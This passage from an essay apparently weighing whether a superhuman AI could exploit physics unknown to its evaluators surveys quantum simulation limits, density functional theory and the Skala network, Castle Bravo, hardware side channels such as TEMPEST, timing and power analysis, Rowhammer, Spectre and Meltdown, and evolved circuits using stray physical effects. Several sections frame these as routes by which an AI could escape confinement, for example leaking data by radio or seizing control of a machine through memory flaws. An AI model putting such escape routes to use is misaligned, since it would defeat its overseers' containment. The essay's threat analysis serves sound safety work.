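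M = p^(3N)

Kohn takes p to be between 3 and 10. Even if p is 3, a computer that can adjust a billion numbers reaches its limit at six electrons. Kohn thought that clever methods might raise the limit to about 20. A hundred electrons would need 3^300, or roughly 10^143, adjustable numbers, a barrier he called the exponential wall.

The wall blocks an exact description of the state, but chemists usually want only an energy, a shape or a reaction rate. As Kohn points out, a wave function that is hopelessly wrong as a whole can still give a very accurate energy. Useful predictions may therefore still be possible, but they depend on someone finding approximations that work.

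Laughlin and Pines claimed that no computer would ever overcome this barrier. Preskill notes that Richard Feynman had already suggested doing so with a computer built from quantum parts. A few hundred such parts could hold a state that nobody could ever write down, and Preskill thinks there is good reason to believe that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any process in nature. He also warned that noise limited the machines of 2018 to about a thousand operations, and that it might be hard to check their answers. A superhuman system with a large, reliable quantum computer could work out things that it could not work out on ordinary chips, but it would first have to obtain one.

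### Why large things behave differently

Even with a very fast computer, users would still have to work out which questions to ask. Anderson (1972) argues in *More Is Different* that knowing the basic laws is not enough to reconstruct the universe, because each level of complexity has its own regularities. He thinks finding them takes as much imagination as finding the basic laws did.

Anderson begins with ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen end is slightly negative, so the molecule should have a permanent electrical direction. But when Anderson was a student, his professor was proving that nothing in a stationary state can have one, because the underlying laws are symmetrical. Both are right, because the nitrogen atom passes through the triangle of hydrogens by quantum tunnelling and turns the pyramid inside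 out about 3 × 10^10 times a second. The true stationary state is an equal mixture of the two pyramids, so it has no electrical direction.

Heavier molecules flip less readily. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy as ammonia, flips at a tenth of the rate, and nobody had seen phosphorus trifluoride flip at all. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps the handedness that the living cell gave it. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but the professor's rule works well for ammonia and is not useful for sugar. In a large enough piece of matter, such as a crystal, a flip would take longer than the age of the universe. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and Anderson also uses it to explain magnets, crystals and superconductors.

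Laughlin and Pines go further and argue that many properties of matter follow from organising principles that hold whatever the atoms are, and that someone who had only the equation could not discover those principles without experiments. For example, sound travels through any solid because solids are stiff, so a person could understand sound perfectly and learn almost nothing about atoms.

This is less of an obstacle than it sounds for an AI trying to do science by thought alone, because the AI would have more than the equation to start from. It would also have a century of published measurements on solids, molecules and cells, and it could look for organising principles in those. Their claim is more convincing for matter unlike anything that people have measured. They say approximate methods are least reliable there, because physicists have tuned those methods to existing experiments. An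 AI looking for a mechanism that no human knows would often be working with such matter.

### The usual approximation and its errors

Most calculations in chemistry and materials science avoid the wall through density functional theory. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Kohn proved that, for matter in its lowest-energy state, the density of its electrons at each point in space determines everything else about it. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. A year later Kohn and Lu Sham turned this into a practical method by writing the energy as

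E[n] = T[n] + V[n] + U[n] + E_xc[n]

Here n is the density, T is the kinetic energy the electrons would have if they did not interact, V is their attraction to the nuclei, and U is the ordinary electric repulsion within a cloud of charge of that density. E_xc, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything else, including the subtler effects that keep electrons apart. The computer starts with a guessed density, calculates the field it creates, solves for each electron separately in that field, and repeats until the density stops changing. The answer would be exact if E_xc were known exactly, but nobody knows its exact form, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations.

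The simplest approximation treats the electrons near each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. It works well for the shapes and stiffness of solids, but it often makes band gaps too small by a factor of two or more. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a solid cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it.

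Physicists have a better method, called GW, which treats the interactions between electrons more carefully but takes more computing time. The simple method's computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and GW's as the fourth power. Suppose the simple method takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes. For 10,000 electrons, the simple method would then take about two years and GW about 19,000 years. GW is also inexact. When Mark van Schilfgaarde, Takao Kotani and Sergey Faleev compared a careful version of it with experiment in 2006, its band gaps were off by about 8% for diamond, one of the simplest crystals, and about 11% for zinc oxide.

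Even an exact calculation for perfect silicon would not be enough to predict what a real block of silicon will do, because the block contains impurities and defects that change its behaviour. Someone would also have to measure these.

These errors matter less if the calculation is only a filter. A laboratory that wants a new material can run a rough calculation on thousands of candidates, discard most of them, apply a better method to the rest and make the last few. The calculation doesn't have to be right about every candidate, as long as a good one remains at the end. An AI could search for a useful molecule in the same way, but it too would have to make and test the final candidates.

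### What machine learning has improved

For about 60 years, chemists improved E_xc by hand, and greater accuracy nearly always required more computing time. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network, Skala, to approximate E_xc. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which the Microsoft team had calculated with slow but very accurate wave-function methods. Skala has 385,217 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

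The standard test, GMTKN55, contains 55 sets of problems about molecules. Chemists want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole, a little over 1% of the energy of a carbon-carbon bond.

| Method | Average error on GMTKN55 (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| revPBE, a cheap conventional method | 8.35 |
| B3LYP, a more expensive one, in wide use since the 1990s | 6.38 |
| ωB97M-V, the best conventional method in the comparison | 3.23 |
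| Skala | 2.80 |

Skala's error is therefore about 13% lower than that of the best conventional method in the comparison, and its computing time grows with molecule size only as fast as that of the less demanding methods. The saving in computing time may matter more than the gain in accuracy. Luise and colleagues mention other methods that use neural networks and reach an error of 2.47, but their designers trained them on parts of the test. Skala does better on the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms, which made up the largest part of its training. Its average error is 0.92 for 183 of the 200 molecules in another standard test, and 1.23 for all 200.

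An error of 2.8 kilocalories per mole is still large for some purposes. Reaction rates depend exponentially on the energy barrier that the molecules must cross, so at room temperature an error of that size in the barrier changes the predicted rate about a hundredfold. Skala's accuracy also varies between sets. It had the lowest error of the eight methods compared on 32 of the 55 sets, but its error on the relative energies of different cages of 60 carbon atoms was more than three times that of B3LYP. GMTKN55 doesn't test band gaps.

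Skala is good evidence that a learning system can find approximations that experts missed in decades of searching. It is weaker evidence that learning can do without slow wave-function calculations, because the network's training examples came from them. Those calculations are practical only for fairly small molecules, so the network has to extrapolate to anything much larger. Luise and colleagues report that accuracy kept improving as they added more varied data, and nobody knows where that improvement will stop.

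### Surprises that the known laws allowed

Superconductivity shows how long it can take to work out a consequence of known laws. A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, in mercury cooled to about four degrees above absolute zero. Anderson says that physicists had every law they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. In that case, they at least knew there was an effect to explain.

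In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's Zurich laboratory, found superconductivity in a ceramic made of copper, oxygen, lanthanum and barium, well above the previous record temperature. Within a year other researchers had found a related copper oxide that superconducts at about 93 kelvin, a temperature liquid nitrogen can reach. The parent compounds of these materials are magnetic insulators. Laughlin and Pines describe the discovery as serendipitous, and in 2000 they wrote that no problem in the physics of their time had received more attention with less success. Carroll still counted high-temperature superconductivity as unexplained in 2021.

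An evaluator in 1985 who read a plan that depended on a ceramic wire with no resistance would probably have concluded that the plan would fail. This case comes close to Yudkowsky's definition of strong uncontainability. The claim would have been easy to check, though, since anyone with a sample, liquid nitrogen and a meter can measure the resistance in an afternoon. Because people found these ceramics, the copper oxides, by making and measuring materials rather than by calculating, the discovery is good evidence that known laws have surprising consequences, but not that pure thought could have found them.

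Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States tried to build the simplest possible cell by removing every gene that a small bacterium could do without. Their first design, based mainly on existing knowledge of molecular biology, did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes to see which ones mattered, and after three rounds of designing, building and testing, they had a cell that grew and divided. It had 473 genes, fewer than any organism known to live independently in nature.

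When they published the result in 2016, nobody knew what 149 of those genes did, although the cell could not grow properly without them. These genes made up almost a third of the simplest known genome that could sustain a living cell. Researchers have since identified likely roles for dozens of them. The remaining unknown functions may be mundane, so this gap in knowledge is not evidence of danger. It does suggest that in biology, unlike in particle physics, important facts are still missing about even the simplest and best-studied cases.

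### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers of the test, Castle Bravo, predicted 6 to 7 megatons and got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It is still the largest American nuclear test. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. According to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*, the authorities had to evacuate more than 230 people, including 28 American servicemen, from three atolls. One of the atolls, Rongelap, became uninhabitable. The fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them died that September.

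People often use Bravo as an example of a missing scientific fact. The bomb used a new solid fuel, lithium deuteride, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the error to scientists who did not realise how much this fuel would add to the explosion. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a fusion fuel, when a neutron hits it. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert, according to the usual story. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into tritium and helium and leave a slower neutron free to react again.

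That reaction is real, and physicists did not understand it well at the time. One of the first published measurements appeared on the day of the test. It covered only one route to tritium and gave a figure about a seventh of the modern value for the whole reaction. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to the modern value.

Yet the usual explanation appears to be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern Los Alamos simulations of Bravo give lithium-7 only a minor part in its yield. Surprised, they asked the rival laboratory at Livermore for an independent check, and its codes gave similar results. They suspect another flaw in the original calculations, perhaps in how these described matter under extreme pressure, and think the true cause may never be fully understood. Simulations also failed in 1954, but the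 new ones come from two laboratories with separate codes and 70 more years of data, which makes them more credible than an explanation adopted soon after the event.

Bravo is a better example for this correction. Within seconds, the test revealed the important fact that the bomb was about twice as powerful as its designers believed. Nobody understood why yet, but measuring the yield didn't require a theory of lithium. However, the test took place at full scale, in the open, near inhabited islands, so the explosion that revealed the fact was also the accident. Bates and Chadwick also show that experts can settle on a wrong explanation and repeat it for decades, including in Los Alamos's own documents. An evaluator who demanded an explanation of a surprising result and received a plausible one might therefore be no safer.

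### What speed can and cannot do

For a superhuman system, as for everyone else, the computation needed for exact solutions would grow exponentially with the number of particles. With a million times as much computing power as a human research group, it could handle only about 20 more two-state particles exactly. With an approximation whose computing time grows as the cube of the number of electrons, it could handle 100 times as many electrons, and with GW about 30 times as many. It would gain far more from finding a better approximation than from running the old ones faster, and the quality of its approximations would depend on ideas and data as well as speed.

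Nobody has shown how good approximations can get, and it is reasonable to doubt that an AI could predict the properties of any material to within 1%, or design a complicated molecular machine that works the first time. But to surprise its evaluators, an AI would not need to predict every material. Unlike a chemist who needs the right answer about a particular drug, it could choose problems for which its approximations happened to work.

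The evaluators face the same limit. If an AI gives them the formula for a new molecule, they cannot calculate exactly what it will do in a human body, and their approximations may be worse than the AI's. Their tools will be least reliable if the molecule is unlike anything that people have measured, which is also when they need those tools most. They would have to make a small amount and test it somewhere that could contain the result.

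## How often have computers in use turned out to have physical behaviour nobody tested for?

A programmer who tells a computer to read a number from memory assumes that the computer fetches the number and changes nothing else in memory. Programmers call this simplified description of the machine an abstraction, because it leaves out the physics. Computer security depends on many abstractions, such as that one program cannot see another's data and that a cipher machine reveals only the enciphered message. These abstractions hold only approximately, because hardware consists of wires that radiate, transistors that take time to switch and stored charge that leaks.

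Engineers test whether the approximation is good enough under the conditions they expect. Since the 1940s, people have repeatedly found conditions under which it fails, in machines that customers were already using. These cases are the most direct evidence for premise 1 as it applies to things people build. They matter for AI because an AI runs on this hardware, and evaluators rely on the same abstractions to confine it.

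### Radio from cipher machines and screens

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy protected their most important teleprinter messages with one-time tapes. A machine called a mixer combined each character of the message with a random character from a tape used only once. Someone who intercepts only the result can learn nothing about the message except its length. This guarantee is mathematical and doesn't cover the mixer's physical behaviour.

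According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, a researcher at Bell Laboratories was testing an encryption machine called a mixer in 1943 when an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. The researcher found that the spikes revealed the original message. Bell had sold the mixer to the military as secure. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from the Corps' cipher centre in New York. They recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

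This is a side channel, a physical by-product of computation that reveals information the designers meant to hide. Bell built a shielded mixer, but it trapped heat and was awkward to maintain, and every machine in the field would have had to be sent back for rebuilding. The Signal Corps rejected the shielded mixer and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across instead. After the war, the people who knew about the problem left and the files were lost. The CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951, on the same model of mixer, by reading messages a quarter of a mile down a signal line.

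American cryptologists then examined their other cipher machines, and every one radiated. They also found that the voltage on a machine's power line changed with the number of rotors moving, and that a microphone in the room could pick up enough sound to reveal the message. Soundproofing the room made the recordings clearer, because it removed the echoes. The NSA history suggests that the Soviet Union knew about radio leaks too, since its 1954 interference standards were stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, which produce much more interference.

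In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a modified television set could pick up a computer screen's radio emissions and reconstruct its contents from a distance. This was mainly how the public learned of the problem. His paper *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* points out that most countries by then legally limited the radio interference that equipment could cause. Manufacturers therefore measured these emissions, but only to see whether they would spoil radio and television reception. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* mentions few published cases in which anyone gained a practical advantage from such emissions, but spies who did so would have little reason to publish it.

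In 2014 Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel wrote software that made a computer's display cable transmit radio signals to a mobile phone up to seven metres away. It sent 13 to 60 bytes per second, enough to send a password in about a second. This makes Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe program, which turns its transistors into a radio, less fanciful. But even at 60 bytes per second, an AI whose files filled a terabyte would need about 500 years to send itself out, and someone would have to leave a suitable receiver nearby.

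### Time and electric power

In the early 1990s, cryptographers usually assumed that an attacker could see the messages going into and out of a device but not the computation in between. In December 1995, the cryptographer Paul Kocher warned in a mailing-list message, *Announce: Timing cryptanalysis of RSA, DH, DSS*, that the time a device takes to compute could reveal its secret key. RSA, the best known of the systems at risk, had by then been public for 18 years.

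An RSA device deciphers a message c by calculating the remainder when c^d is divided by a public number n. The exponent d is the secret key. In a simple method, the device goes through the binary digits of d one at a time. It squares its running result at every digit and does an extra multiplication only when the digit is 1, so the total time depends on the key. Each multiplication also takes slightly more or less time depending on the numbers involved. Someone who knows many messages and how long each took can therefore test guesses about the key one digit at a time. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Kocher describes the attack as requiring little computation.

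The repair was cheap. Before using the secret key, the device multiplies c by r^e, where r is a random number and e is the public exponent. Because of the way RSA relates e to d,

(c × r^e)^d = c^d × r

up to multiples of n, so dividing by r gives the right answer. The attacker no longer knows which number the device worked on, and the timings stop being informative. RSA Data Security, the company that sold the system, put the loss of speed at 2 to 10%.

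Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun extended the idea to electric power in a 1999 paper. The current a chip draws varies slightly with the data it handles. This variation may be far smaller than the noise in a single recording, but averaging many recordings reveals it. An analyst guesses a small part of the key, uses the guess to predict one bit inside the calculation, and sorts the recordings into two groups by whether the predicted bit is 0 or 1. The groups' averages differ at the moment the chip handles that bit if the guess is right, and are nearly the same if it is wrong. With N recordings split evenly, the uncertainty in the difference is about 2σ/√N, where σ is the noise in one recording. After a million recordings, a signal a hundredth as large as the noise is therefore about five times the uncertainty.

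A chip's power use could reveal its secret values, and the equipment to measure it could cost less than $400. Chip designers responded by splitting the secret values into random parts or evening out the current, which made chips somewhat slower and larger. American cryptologists had seen cipher machines leak information through their power lines more than 40 years earlier, but they kept it secret, so civilian designers had to discover the danger for themselves.

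### Rowhammer

Nearly every modern computer uses dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) as its main memory. Each cell stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The cells lie in rows, and to read one, the chip has to open its whole row by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. Lowering the voltage closes the row. Because the charge leaks, the computer refreshes every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. Programs rely on reads changing nothing and on writes changing only the address written to.

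Manufacturers cut the cost of memory by packing cells closer together, but smaller cells hold less charge and closer cells disturb each other more. In 2014 Kim, Daly and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that a program could corrupt data in rows it never accessed by repeatedly opening and closing a neighbouring row. The changing voltage makes some cells in the adjacent rows leak faster, so they lose their bits before the next refresh, an effect now known as Rowhammer. In the most susceptible chips, 139,000 openings between refreshes were enough. A program can open a row about once every 55 nanoseconds, or 1.2 million times between refreshes, which is more than eight times that number.

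The researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel controlled the memory with programmable circuit boards in a heated chamber. They filled a memory module with a known pattern, opened one row repeatedly, as fast as possible, for 64 milliseconds, then read everything back to check for changes. Of 129 modules made between 2008 and 2014, 110 showed errors, including modules from all three major manufacturers. The earliest affected module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was affected.

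Rowhammer also worked on ordinary computers. A short program that only read from memory and needed no special permissions changed 22,871 bits on one Intel machine and 59 on an AMD machine. A control version read a single address repeatedly, so the computer kept that row of memory open, and no bits changed. The errors therefore came from opening and closing rows, not from reading.

An evaluator who reviewed this program in 2011 would have seen instructions to read two addresses millions of times and write nothing, and would reasonably have concluded that the program could not alter any data. This is very close to strong uncontainability, because the program looks useless to anyone who does not know how memory cells disturb each other. The evaluator could also easily have run the program on a spare computer and checked the memory afterwards.

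Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip in 1970 that cells could disturb each other, and they tested for it, but they still missed the errors or shipped chips despite them. A search for the leakiest cells would have missed almost all the cells that failed under hammering. A complete test would also have been slow. Hammering each of the 262,144 rows in a two-gigabyte module for 64 milliseconds takes 4.7 hours, and that covers only one pattern of stored data. *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016) estimated that a test able to reveal every such error could take days or weeks.

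Some people in the industry already knew about Rowhammer in 2012. Intel filed several patent applications on "row hammer" that year. Onur Mutlu, who led the academic group, recalls in *Retrospective* (2023) that companies were aware of the problem when he and three students spent that summer at Intel. According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, people first considered it a reliability problem. An engineer could have known that unusual workloads sometimes corrupted data without realising that an attacker could corrupt it on purpose. In 2015, Google's security researchers showed that such an attack was possible by using Rowhammer to take full control of a computer.

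For machines already sold, the only practical repair was to refresh the memory more often, which costs speed and energy. Kim and colleagues had proposed something cheaper. Each time a row closes, the computer refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability p. If p is 0.001, the chance of refreshing a particular neighbour is 0.0005 each time, and the chance of never refreshing it during 139,000 openings is

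(1 − 0.0005)^139,000 ≈ 10^-30

This works regardless of why the charge leaks, as long as the damage is confined to adjacent rows and takes many openings to occur. But in later chips it took far fewer openings, about 10,000 by 2023 according to Mutlu. At that number the same formula gives 0.7%, which is far too high, so designers have to refresh more often and accept more overhead.

Memory makers added their own protection to DDR4, the next generation of DRAM, and said the new chips were free of Rowhammer. The protection tracked heavily used rows and refreshed their neighbours. In 2020 Mutlu and other researchers bypassed it by repeatedly accessing many rows at once.

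### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws in computer processors, Spectre and Meltdown. A processor is supposed to keep a program from learning anything about data it has no permission to read, and to ensure that a cancelled instruction has no effect. But since the mid-1990s, processors have saved time by guessing which instructions come next and starting them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results.

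When a processor cancels an instruction, the data that instruction fetched stays in the cache, a small and very fast memory. A program can tell what is there because cached data arrives sooner. If the choice of what to fetch depended on a secret, the program can learn something about the secret from the timing. The Meltdown attack let a program read the operating system's memory on most Intel processors made since 1995. The Spectre attack made other programs leak their own data, and it affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm.

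In these flaws, unlike Rowhammer, every component behaved as its designers intended. The designers knew that cached data arrived sooner, and cryptographers had published attacks based on cache timing more than ten years earlier. But people had missed what the components' behaviours made possible in combination. Once researchers started looking in the right place, several teams discovered the flaws independently within about a year. In July 2017 the security researcher Anders Fogh published a failed attempt at something very like Meltdown.

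The repair for Meltdown separated the operating system's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs. It slowed programs by anywhere from almost nothing to around 30%, depending on how often they called on the operating system. Researchers in Graz had designed this separation in 2017 to stop a lesser leak, and it turned out to stop Meltdown too. Spectre was harder to repair because processors get much of their speed from guessing ahead, and researchers kept finding new versions for years.

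### Memory since 2023

A program can also disturb memory by holding a row open. Yağlıkçı, Luo and colleagues found this in tests of 164 DDR4 chips (*RowPress*, 2023). Keeping the row open for 7.8 microseconds each time, about 200 times the minimum, cut the number of openings needed to change a bit by a factor of 17.6 on average. In extreme cases, a single opening of 30 milliseconds was enough. Fewer than 0.013% of the cells that failed this way also failed under Rowhammer, so a test for Rowhammer would have missed nearly all of them. Here too the industry had some knowledge of the effect, which two earlier Micron patents called "RAS Clobber". *ColumnKeeper* (2026) reports that all rows in one manufacturer's newer chips are vulnerable to RowPress, compared with about 60% in its older ones.

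The memory cells in a column share a wire that carries their data out, and using one row repeatedly changes the voltage on that wire. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) showed in *ColumnDisturb* that this can disturb up to 3,072 rows at once, whereas Rowhammer reaches only a few. They found the effect in chips from all three manufacturers, including four chips of HBM2, a stacked memory used in AI processors. In most chips the errors take longer to appear than the usual 64 milliseconds between refreshes, so refreshing prevents them. But one module failed after 63.6 milliseconds, and the researchers expect later generations to be worse.

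Rowhammer has continued to work after several fixes. In 2024, researchers attacked DDR5, the generation after DDR4, and changed bits on only one of ten devices, as SecurityWeek reported. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google then studied DDR5's built-in protection more closely. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) describes their attack, which changed bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested and took control of a computer in as little as 109 seconds. The nine devices that passed the earlier test may also have been vulnerable, to a sequence of memory accesses that the earlier researchers had not found.

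Graphics cards, which also run AI models, have the same weakness. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto changed bits in the memory of an NVIDIA card, and NVIDIA advised customers to switch on error correction. Error correction stores extra bits with each chunk of data, which let it repair one wrong bit and detect two. But it may treat three wrong bits as one and return false data without warning. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the same team got past this protection in August 2026. A day of hammering one section of a card's memory caused 11 errors that the system detected but could not repair, and one that it missed. The team also used the attack to gain full control of the computer the card was in.

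A more thorough defence is to count every opening of every row. The industry has approved a standard for this, but when Google described Phoenix, it noted that DDR5 systems did not yet support the standard. *JENGA* (2026) describes how a program can exploit such counters to disrupt the timing of systems that must respond on schedule. Counting also requires a limit on openings, which depends on measurements of how many are safe. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleDisturb*, found that holding two neighbouring rows open for different lengths of time reduced the lowest number of openings that caused an error by 16% per module on average, and by 52% in the worst case. A limit set from earlier measurements could therefore be too high.

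In October 2026 AMD made a more cautious way of refreshing DDR5 the default in new firmware for some of its processors. There were still no confirmed Rowhammer attacks outside research, according to Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*. The costs that researchers have measured or simulated for various repairs differ widely:

| Repair | Cost | Source |
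|---|---|---|
| Random refreshing of neighbours, against Rowhammer | 0.2% slower | Kim and colleagues |
| Adjusting two existing defences to cover RowPress | One 3.6% slower, the other 0.6% faster | Yağlıkçı and colleagues |
| Refreshing DDR5 three times as often, against Phoenix | 8.4% slower | Antipov |
| Wider safety margins, against ScaleDisturb | 8.8% slower | Wang and colleagues |
| Refreshing all rows more often, against ColumnDisturb | 42.1% less work done | Yüksel and colleagues |
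| Refreshing only the rows at risk from ColumnDisturb | About 12% less work done | Yüksel and colleagues |

Twelve years after the first paper, physicists and engineers were still working out why the cells fail. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) reported that existing device models did not fully explain the errors seen in real chips, and offered simulations that match them better. Attackers and defenders had both worked without a complete theory. An AI would not need one either, and its evaluators could not rely on physics textbooks to recognise the danger.

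### How well the cases support the argument

Nobody can estimate a rate from these cases, because researchers seldom publish unsuccessful searches and the cases that become famous are the ones that mattered. The history of memory chips is more informative. Specialists have tested them with similar equipment for over a decade and still found RowPress in 2023 and ColumnDisturb in 2025. Both effects, like Rowhammer before them, get worse as memory cells shrink. Engineers have to check chips for new behaviour every time a factory changes its process, even though the change introduces no new physical forces.

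Premise 2, that a superhuman system could find such facts before people do, is more plausible for computer hardware than for almost anything else. Bednorz and Müller had to make a new ceramic before they could discover that it was a superconductor, but an AI looking for flaws in computers would already be running on one. It could try millions of sequences of memory accesses in the time a chemist takes to prepare a sample. However, the researchers who discovered these effects used special boards that control memory directly, and Google says an attacker needs a detailed understanding of the particular memory system. An AI confined to an ordinary computer would have to infer much about its memory system from which bits changed.

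An AI could sometimes learn of such behaviour by reading instead of experimenting. Some of Intel's patent applications on row hammer became public before Kim and colleagues published their paper, and Micron had described RowPress under another name. A system that had read every patent might have known about these effects when its evaluators did not. The danger therefore depends more on what the people running a particular test know than on how many facts no human knows. Those people may not have read the patents or had access to classified files.

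None of these effects would let a program on an isolated computer act directly on the wider world. Radio leaks need a receiver within range, timing attacks need someone to take measurements, and Rowhammer changes bits only in memory rows close to the ones the program opens, though those rows may hold another program's data. But a small physical effect can have much larger consequences. Operating systems store permissions in memory, so one changed bit in the right place can give an attacker control of the whole machine, including its ordinary network connection.

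The most serious of these attacks, including Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown, matter because a program shares hardware with something it should not touch. An evaluator can therefore limit the harm from flaws nobody has found yet by giving an AI its own computer, with no network connection and nothing valuable on it, where such an attack would achieve little. The Toronto researchers similarly advise against letting different customers share a graphics card. Isolation is much harder once an AI is in general use, because people want it connected to their files and to the internet. Engineers then have to rely on software to keep programs apart, and software can do that only as well as the hardware allows.

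## Have automatic searches used physics their designers did not know about?

The researchers who discovered Rowhammer knew how memory cells work and set out to disturb them. Automatic searches have turned up other unexpected effects in hardware. In these searches, a program generates designs, scores them and keeps the best, with no theory of why any of them work. Some have found and used effects that the people who designed the search had not considered, which makes them relevant to premises 2 and 3.

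Many of these searches use an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random designs and, in each round or "generation", copies the better ones with small random changes.

### A circuit that told two tones apart

Adrian Thompson's 1996 conference paper *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes a search of this kind on a real chip. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

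Many people thought the task could not be done. An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock or a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. The search could use 100 cells in a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

A string of 1,800 bits set up the 100 cells, so there were about 10^542 possible settings. Thompson began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and added up the output voltage during each burst. The score was

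fitness = |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| / 10

where S₁ and S₁₀ are the totals for the two tones. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score nothing. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 were offspring of parents that the program chose with a bias towards high scores, with 2.7 random changes each on average. A test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations required about 250,000 tests and between two and three weeks.

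None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By generation 1,400, the best one gave mostly high voltage for one tone and mostly low for the other. A little later, the best circuit's output had waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

The waveforms looked absurd because the cells were not working as logic gates. A logic gate consists of a few transistors that amplify so strongly that their output normally jumps to one of two voltages, which designers treat as 0 and 1. Designers follow rules that keep gates working this way, such as using a clock to control feedback loops, but Thompson's search was not restricted by them.

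He then worked out which cells the final circuit needed. About half had no connection through which they could affect the output. A program then held cells at constant values, one after another, and undid any change that lowered the score. Thirty-two cells had to remain free, including some with no path to the output. One of these cells badly degraded the circuit when held constant. No other cell used its output, though signals between other cells did pass through it. Thompson suspected that the cells with no path to the output acted through the power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

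Thompson and a colleague later found that while the input was high, for up to half a millisecond, they could detect no activity anywhere in the circuit. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output was correct for the length of the pulse that had just ended. The unconnected cells influenced the circuit because they lay beside signal paths whose delays were critical, but this did not explain how the chip measured the pulse's length. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the effect. The researchers' best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not confirm it.

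The circuit was less fragile than retellings tend to suggest. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers who run such searches, write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree Celsius range that the population had experienced during the search. When he heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones was wrong a small fraction of the time. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same type, but it did not stop working.

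### The oscillator that was a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, 2002) describes a search that used equipment outside the circuit. Layzell had built a board on which a computer could connect components through programmable switches. He gave it ten transistors and no capacitors, and searched for a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal.

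Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise:

fitness = a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency in 20 samples gives steadier signals a higher score. A circuit with a frequency of 60 hertz or less scored only a, because Layzell wanted to be sure he was not detecting hum from the British mains supply, which alternates at 50 hertz.

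Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope their signals were weak and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the circuit board's metal tracks serving as an aerial. Those signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. Many of the circuits that did not oscillate were so sensitive to electric charge that their output voltage rose when someone's hand came near.

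Layzell had anticipated one stray signal and excluded it, but had not considered the computers as a source of another. List-based tests fail through such omissions. This one involved no unknown science, since any radio engineer could have explained the effect. Thompson's timing mechanism is better evidence for premise 1, because two specialists studied it closely and still could not identify it.

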